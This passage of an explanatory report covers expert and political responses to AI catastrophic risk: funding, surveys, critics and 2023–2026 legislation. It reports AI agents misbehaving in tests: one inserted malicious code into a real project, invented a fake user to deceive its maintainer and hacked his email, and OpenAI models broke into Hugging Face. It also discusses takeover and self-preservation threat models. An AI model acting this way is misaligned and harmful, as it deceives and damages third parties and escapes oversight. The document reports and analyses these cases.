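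More than 8,000 people have signed the open letter linked to the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The letter calls for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want, and mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. The signatures made safety a respectable research topic. But hardly anyone could object to what the letter calls for, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories feared a catastrophe.

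The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, was much blunter: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the day of its release, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. LeCun had not signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, told Roose that he kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about specific dangers and remedies could all sign. It gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign.

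Donors linked to effective altruism provided much of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.2 million. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, transferred at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists another $1.4 million in February 2023, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists $4.0 million in April, a month before the statement. These four sums total about $17 million. Open Philanthropy ended its support in October 2023 with a final $1.9 million, which Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes as about a year's running costs.

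This money paid for staff who could draft a statement and collect signatures, but it can't explain why famous scientists signed. Some signatories had other interests. Russell's centre held an Open Philanthropy grant, and the chief executives had products to sell. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures are more informative, because both men were warning the public about their own life's work.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

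Hinton knew the arguments long before he acted on them. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Raffi Khatchadourian reports Hinton saying he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. Hinton was already gloomy about how governments would use it, but carried on because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In May 2023 he left Google and told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

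Hinton's explanation was technical and didn't depend on future generations or expected value. He had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains, and came to suspect that digital systems learn better. Thousands of copies of one model can each train on different data and combine the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what all of them have learned. People can share knowledge only by talking or writing, which is far slower. Hinton also noted that a chatbot holds much more knowledge than any one person, though it has perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

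Bengio had been closer to the AI safety field. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, traces his change of mind to the arrival of ChatGPT. He had already read Russell's book on controlling AI and heard similar worries from students, but had not changed his own research. "You could say I feel lost," he told the BBC. In July 2023, he told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even a century, but now thought it could come within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

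Money from effective altruists is a poor explanation for Bengio's change of mind. Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, about six years before he began warning about AI's dangers. Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute also helped fund LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025 to build safer AI. That support gives his views more reach, but he had already formed them when it came.

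The movement's arguments probably mattered more than its money. Russell's work gave Bengio an account of what could go wrong, and effective altruist donors had helped Russell build his field. But Bengio and Hinton had known such arguments for years, and both changed their minds within months of seeing ChatGPT and its successor. They could be wrong about why they changed their minds, but the timing supports their explanation that the models persuaded them. LeCun was not persuaded by the same models and arguments.

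### The warnings of 2026

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. More than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. It makes no policy recommendations. The second edition, from February 2026, concluded that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

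By the autumn, individual scientists were more alarmed. In September, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano feared an "irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

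Christiano expanded on this in November at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. Hinton, who hosted, admitted that he and his colleagues had always assumed that networks smarter than people would be a good thing, according to Shivaune Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano then defined an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while ordinary people and presidents alike are powerless to stop them. He thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He puts the risk in the first year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Together, these figures imply a risk of roughly 25% in each of the following two years.

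Christiano illustrated the danger with a test the UK AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's Claude. The AI agent posted malicious code to a real software project, then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. It also hacked the maintainer's email, according to Shivaune Field.

These warnings are good evidence that people who follow AI closely have become more worried, but weaker evidence that the worry has spread to new people. Christiano, for example, helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was at the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015 and advised Open Philanthropy on AI a year later. Finding out what other researchers think requires surveying many of them.

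### What researchers say when asked

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the results. AI Impacts received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

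For one question, respondents supposed that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

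Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random.

| What respondents estimated the chance of | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| The same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% |

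The first and third figures can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. The people who answered the third question probably gave a higher number because the wording suggested a specific scenario. A median of 5% therefore means something like "unlikely, but not negligible" and is too imprecise for exact calculations.

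The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, recruited specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, with prizes for useful arguments. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates for AI causing human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The tournament also used a stricter definition of extinction, under which fewer than 5,000 people survive, so a future in which billions live under AI control would not count.

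The superforecasters underestimated AI. They gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute reviewed the forecasts later that year, it found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the experts' better forecast on the Olympiad may not be a good reason to trust them about extinction.

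For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 replies (10%). About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field attended. Respondents rated nine statements and tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

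| Statement | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI (AI better at science than the best scientists) is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
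| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

The least worried people also knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But worry could instead be the cause, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The test also covered "coherent extrapolated volition", a term Yudkowsky coined, so it partly measured contact with his community.

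### How wording and self-selection change the answers

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Respondents to AI Impacts' own survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In the persuasion tournament's companion study of college graduates, estimates of the risk from AI fell nearly a millionfold when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

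Self-selection can matter just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports how people who had come to hear about the subject answered a version of AI Impacts' question. Their median answer before the event began was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

Critics have accused AI Impacts of a similar bias, for instance in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, AI Impacts' lead researcher, accepts in its *FAQ* that safety researchers are probably more likely to reply. But only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or not at all, the median was still 5%.

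Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, paid for the survey. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one donor, and that much of the money went to respondents as payment for taking part, which was meant to reduce bias. AI Impacts has also published its questions and anonymised data. The funders probably had more influence on the decision to ask about extinction than on the answers.

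The 85% who didn't reply may still think differently. But even if all of them consider the risk to be zero, about 1,000 published AI researchers in the survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. That is only 6% of those AI Impacts contacted, but far too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics.

### The case against

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for over a decade, puts the risk below 0.01%, compared with 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio, according to a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). LeCun argues that a system trained to predict text learns too little about the physical world to plan well, so language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He compares designing safety measures for superintelligence now to making jet airliners safe before anyone has invented the jet engine. He also thinks people confuse intelligence with a desire for power. In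 his view, humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, whereas engineers can choose an AI system's goals and build in limits.

LeCun's predictions about language models have held up badly. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions of this kind. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to do without planning. LeCun may still be right that human-level intelligence needs a different design, especially for robots. Most of Field's respondents also declined to say that existing methods were enough.

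LeCun's point about the desire for power is stronger, but it doesn't answer the main argument for worrying. The agent in the UK test lied to a person who stood in the way of its task, though it had no ambition to rule anyone. That is far from a takeover, but it suggests that building in limits is harder than he expects.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will transform the economy, but expect it to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which factories took some 40 years to use well because they had to reorganise their work. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it each take time. They think businesses won't give an untested system control of anything important, so there will be time to find faults. They also think access limits, monitoring and audits can keep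 a system under control even if its goals are imperfect. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may build AI, since restrictions concentrate power. They argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on.

Much of this is still true at the end of 2026. Organisations are adopting AI more slowly than laboratories are improving it, and high test scores still exaggerate how useful a model is at work. Nobody has found a better basis for the probabilities, as the survey answers show. The weak point is the assumption that people will test systems thoroughly before trusting them. Developers have given AI agents access to the internet, email and software projects while still discovering how they behave, and tests are less reassuring if models can recognise them.

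Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender object to this whole way of thinking. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and two colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Readers imagine a mind behind the text because they are used to human writers. The models also repeat prejudices in their training data and use a lot of energy. In a later paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres add that nobody can test AGI for safety because nobody can say what it is supposed to do. They want engineers to build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose instead. Gebru and Bender also think that talk of extinction distracts from the people whom AI already harms.

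"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" described real harms in 2021. Models still produce biased answers and false statements, and their energy use has grown enormously. But if "parrot" means that a model can only recombine what people have already written, the new mathematical proofs that models have produced refute it. The term may well be accurate if it means that models don't understand words as people do, but that offers little reassurance, because malicious code works whether or not its author understands it.

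### How much scientists agree

Most researchers who answer surveys accept that the risk from AI is real. In AI Impacts' survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is nearly four times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed. There is no consensus, however, because LeCun, Gebru and Bender reject the claim outright.

Scientists are divided on whether the risk is large. In Field's survey, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people generally overstate it. The typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, far below the median of 25% among the AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026, though the leaders were asked about catastrophe from any cause. The most famous scientists tend to give higher figures than the typical researcher,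 so a list of their names makes agreement look stronger than it is.

There is little sign that most researchers think catastrophic risk from AI deserves priority over other harms. In AI Impacts' survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but the question covered any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. When respondents rated 11 possible dangers over the next 30 years, 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern, behind inequality and bias. Most respondents thought the problem of AI doing what people ask for instead of what they want was very important, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

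Opinion may have shifted since then. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about the future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so it is uncertain whether support for a slowdown has grown. A researcher could also want a slowdown because of jobs, misinformation or cyberattacks without thinking that preventing extinction should be the top priority.

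## 2022 to 2026: officials and lawmakers

Governments took up the risk of AI catastrophe in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Effective altruist donors had already spent years funding people who could advise governments, and some of those people were soon working for ministers and senators. Grant records and staff lists document many of these links but rarely show whether a politician would have acted differently without them.

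### Britain and the Bletchley summit

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. The next month Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. That spring he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Sunak's other advisers on AI included Henry de Zoete in Downing Street and Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who helped prepare an international summit.

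All three men had made their careers in business or politics, not in effective altruist organisations, but the taskforce had links to the movement's network. Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy, as well as Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. One of its first research partners was the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) notes that Politico had by then traced the growing influence in both countries of groups linked to effective altruism.

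Sunak also wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, a role that would bring companies and diplomats to London. In a speech that October he warned that people could lose control of AI completely, but called this an unlikely and extreme case and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, more than 20 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety attended, as did groups outside the movement such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the organisers had left out the workers and communities most affected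 by AI.

Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the summit. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, but companies give them access voluntarily. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. American states later required companies to publish similar plans.

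### Fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for technical specialists to work in American government. Its co-founder told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made. They then talk to possible hosts, and Horizon pays for the placement if both sides agree. The Horizon Fellowship advertises one to two years of funding, and in 2026 it was still recruiting for jobs starting in 2027.

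Horizon's money came largely from effective altruist donors. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Open Philanthropy had also run its own fellowship, which has ended, according to its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page. It records $2.87 million for the 2022 group.

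*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises a Politico investigation that found more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, had three main allies on AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was proposing licences for AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

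Horizon names its fellows on its website, although Lazzaro calls this influence covert. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, also allows non-profits to pay people who work in government. A better objection is that fellows may have conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

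Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology, and lets their hosts direct all of their work. The Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also supplied fellows to the conservative Heritage Foundation. An unnamed source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism.

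Horizon's own profiles show that two fellows worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department. The role of a Horizon fellow in the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is less clear. While the fellow was there, the office worked with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked if the fellow had helped to write it. Banks also had many reasons of his own to be tough on China. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence act.

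Fellows matter partly because Congress has few experts of its own. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) recounts that Congress lost its in-house technology advisers in 1995. In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was the first to advertise such a job.

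Like Horizon, TechCongress supplies specialists to Congress. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 130 technologists placed on Capitol Hill, 30 of whom became full-time staff. Even a small programme can have lasting effects if its fellows stay. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by a charity evaluator, reports that every Horizon fellow who had finished by then remained in policy or public service. A donor who pays for AI specialists can therefore influence which issues Congress considers without dictating the specialists' views.

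Matsakis describes three think tanks that appeared in 2023. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money through Rethink Priorities, which had an Open Philanthropy grant for work on AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute had once helped spread effective altruism student groups but by then kept his distance from the movement. His backers were anonymous donors from technology and finance.

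### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND is a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s. Jason Matheny, the first director of CSET, became RAND's president in 2022 after working on technology and national security in Joe Biden's White House. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million of this, for policy training and a research fund, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the other $10.5 million, dated October 2023.

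In the same month, Biden signed an executive order on AI, which contained 150 requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers*. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists privacy, discrimination and jobs among the order's subjects, which means much of it had little to do with catastrophe.

Section 4 was closest to what effective altruists had been asking for. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. No model was known to have been trained with that much computing at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not require a licence, so a company could report a dangerous result and still release the model.

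The evidence on RAND's part in this comes in several grades:

- **On the record.** Matheny told a staff meeting days before the signing that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a coming White House action. A RAND spokesperson later acknowledged giving initial recommendations for some provisions.
- **Reported by Politico, partly from unnamed sources.** RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.
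- **Inferred by a critic.** In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Matheny, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz argued that the order adopted all six recommendations from a RAND official's Senate testimony.

A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That statement is compatible with his staff having helped, and with his own remark about their analyses.

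Cruz's comparison is weaker than it looks, because officials had been discussing similar measures for months before the testimony he meant. That testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), dates from 19 September, about six weeks before the order. By then, leading companies had also promised the White House that they would test their models. The recommendations could have shaped the order, or RAND and the White House could both have drawn on the same discussions.

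The letter also contains errors. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, though most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described Matheny as a current member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but VentureBeat had reported in January 2024 that Matheny left it at the end of 2023. Cruz was right that RAND both received a grant from people worried about AI and contributed to the policy. But Open Philanthropy's money was a small part of RAND's income, most of which comes from government.

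Politico quoted an unnamed biosecurity researcher who accused effective altruist funders of "an epic infiltration" of Washington. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into" policymaking. He rejected the idea that anyone had duped those officials. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that the movement's beliefs were not "particularly helpful" and that RAND was not set up to push an ideology.

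On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* makes a similar charge about the chip export controls of October 2022. It points out that senior White House officials had written in favour of such controls while at CSET. Those publications are good evidence that the officials wanted the controls, but don't show that effective altruism was the reason, because many security officials with no link to the movement wanted them too.

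Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting rules. Good Ventures kept funding RAND, with $6 million in August 2024 (*RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*) and another $2.5 million in May 2025 (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). The government's AI Safety Institute, where Christiano had been head of AI safety, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The threshold of 10^26 operations also outlasted the order because state lawmakers had copied it.

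### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help to develop and promote a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement and was partly funded with effective altruist money. Encode Justice was a youth campaign on AI, and Economic Security California Action came from the movement for a guaranteed income, so the coalition was broader than effective altruism.

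The final bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modified versions. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, for example from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the law would have protected whistleblowers.

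OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought it would hurt universities and open models, because developers might be liable for what other people did with their work. Other critics argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for the dangers the bill addressed. Opponents also noticed that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a company that might sell safety services to developers, and he later gave up his shares.

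Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Wiener narrowed it in August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting when the state could sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for risky purposes. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security".

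He had a point, since cheaper models keep catching up with expensive ones. But a law that covered smaller models would have burdened the start-ups and universities that opponents wanted to protect. A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the size rule can't have been his whole objection. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases and most of the legal exposure that came with it. It also drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed, including Li.

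### The laws that passed

New York's RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes, followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Bores's 2026 run for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry.

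| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
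| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
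| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The fines are small for the companies concerned: $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which the full duties begin. SB 1047's lower penalty would have been around $10 million for a model whose computing cost $100 million, and much more for later models. The new laws rely mainly on publicity. If a company breaks its published safety plan, regulators, journalists and its own employees can point to the specific commitment it broke. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

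Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which, like the other two laws, applies to large frontier developers. It takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028. The audits bring back one of the main duties in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than two years earlier.

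From Muehlhauser's 2023 list of policies, states have adopted incident reporting and, in Illinois, outside checks. The federal government has kept some chip export controls, which were not on his list. Licences, chip tracking and compulsory off-switches have not become law. The measures that survived require companies to disclose what they are doing, and most large developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily.

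### Why politicians in both parties agreed

Many of the lawmakers who support AI safety rules start from national security, and few talk about future generations or expected value. In September 2023 the Democrat Maggie Hassan and the Republican Mitt Romney led a Senate hearing on how advanced technology might threaten the country. Two of the three witnesses came from RAND and CSET (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Romney later joined senators from both parties in proposing federal oversight of models that might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or launch cyberattacks. The movement's funding probably mattered here, because it had helped determine which experts were available. But the senators had chosen the subject, and Congress often worries about foreign enemies with dangerous weapons.

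Concern for child safety has brought in other allies, although protecting children from chatbots has never been an effective altruist priority. In September 2025, parents told senators that chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal then introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The two senators have also proposed mandatory testing of advanced AI for catastrophic dangers, including loss of control.

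Distrust of technology companies helps unite these causes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year restriction on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators who disagreed about what states should do could still agree that the industry should not escape regulation for a decade.

The incidents of summer 2026 gave lawmakers another reason to act. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. In September ten House members wrote to House leaders asking them to act quickly. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) lists seven Democrats, led by Don Beyer of Virginia, and three Republicans: Jay Obernolte of California, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The ten members complained that OpenAI had taken about a week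 to notice the break-in, and concluded that Congress could not rely on companies' own testing and reporting. Hawley opened an investigation in the Senate.

Forlini reports that the letter came while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". The Republicans who signed it therefore took some political risk. They were also about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections, and signing a letter is much easier than passing a law.

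Support for federal standards can also have a commercial motive. After the Democrats won the midterms, the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 1047, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). A national standard could protect the public better than a few state laws, but it could also replace those laws with something weaker.

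### What national security professionals think

A September 2026 survey suggests that concern about AI extends well beyond elected politicians. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department.

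The result that drew most attention was that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050, at or above the level they found acceptable. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% represents about 34 people, less than a third of the whole sample. Respondents chose from ranges of probability. Twenty-five of the 34 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and the other nine chose the same range for both, so some of them may think the risk is just below their limit. The foreword's statement that "a majority of respondents" were at or above their limit is therefore too strong.

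Respondents disagreed widely about how much risk is acceptable. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Another 24% were too unsure to name a figure.

The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the wider project. Its president, Max Tegmark, had already urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of advanced AI, which he calls the "Compton constant" after a physicist on the atomic bomb project. The foreword also uses "Compton constant" for what the survey set out to measure. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and many of the detailed results don't help the institute's case. The partnership probably influenced the choice of questions more than the answers.

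The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 93% of those who replied had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who consider AI important. The survey can't show what the typical officer or diplomat thinks. However, it closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so that news did not inflate the answers.

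The median respondent saw a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page misreports the 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. Only 40% put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more, and a majority put the risk of extinction in the next 50 years below 1%.

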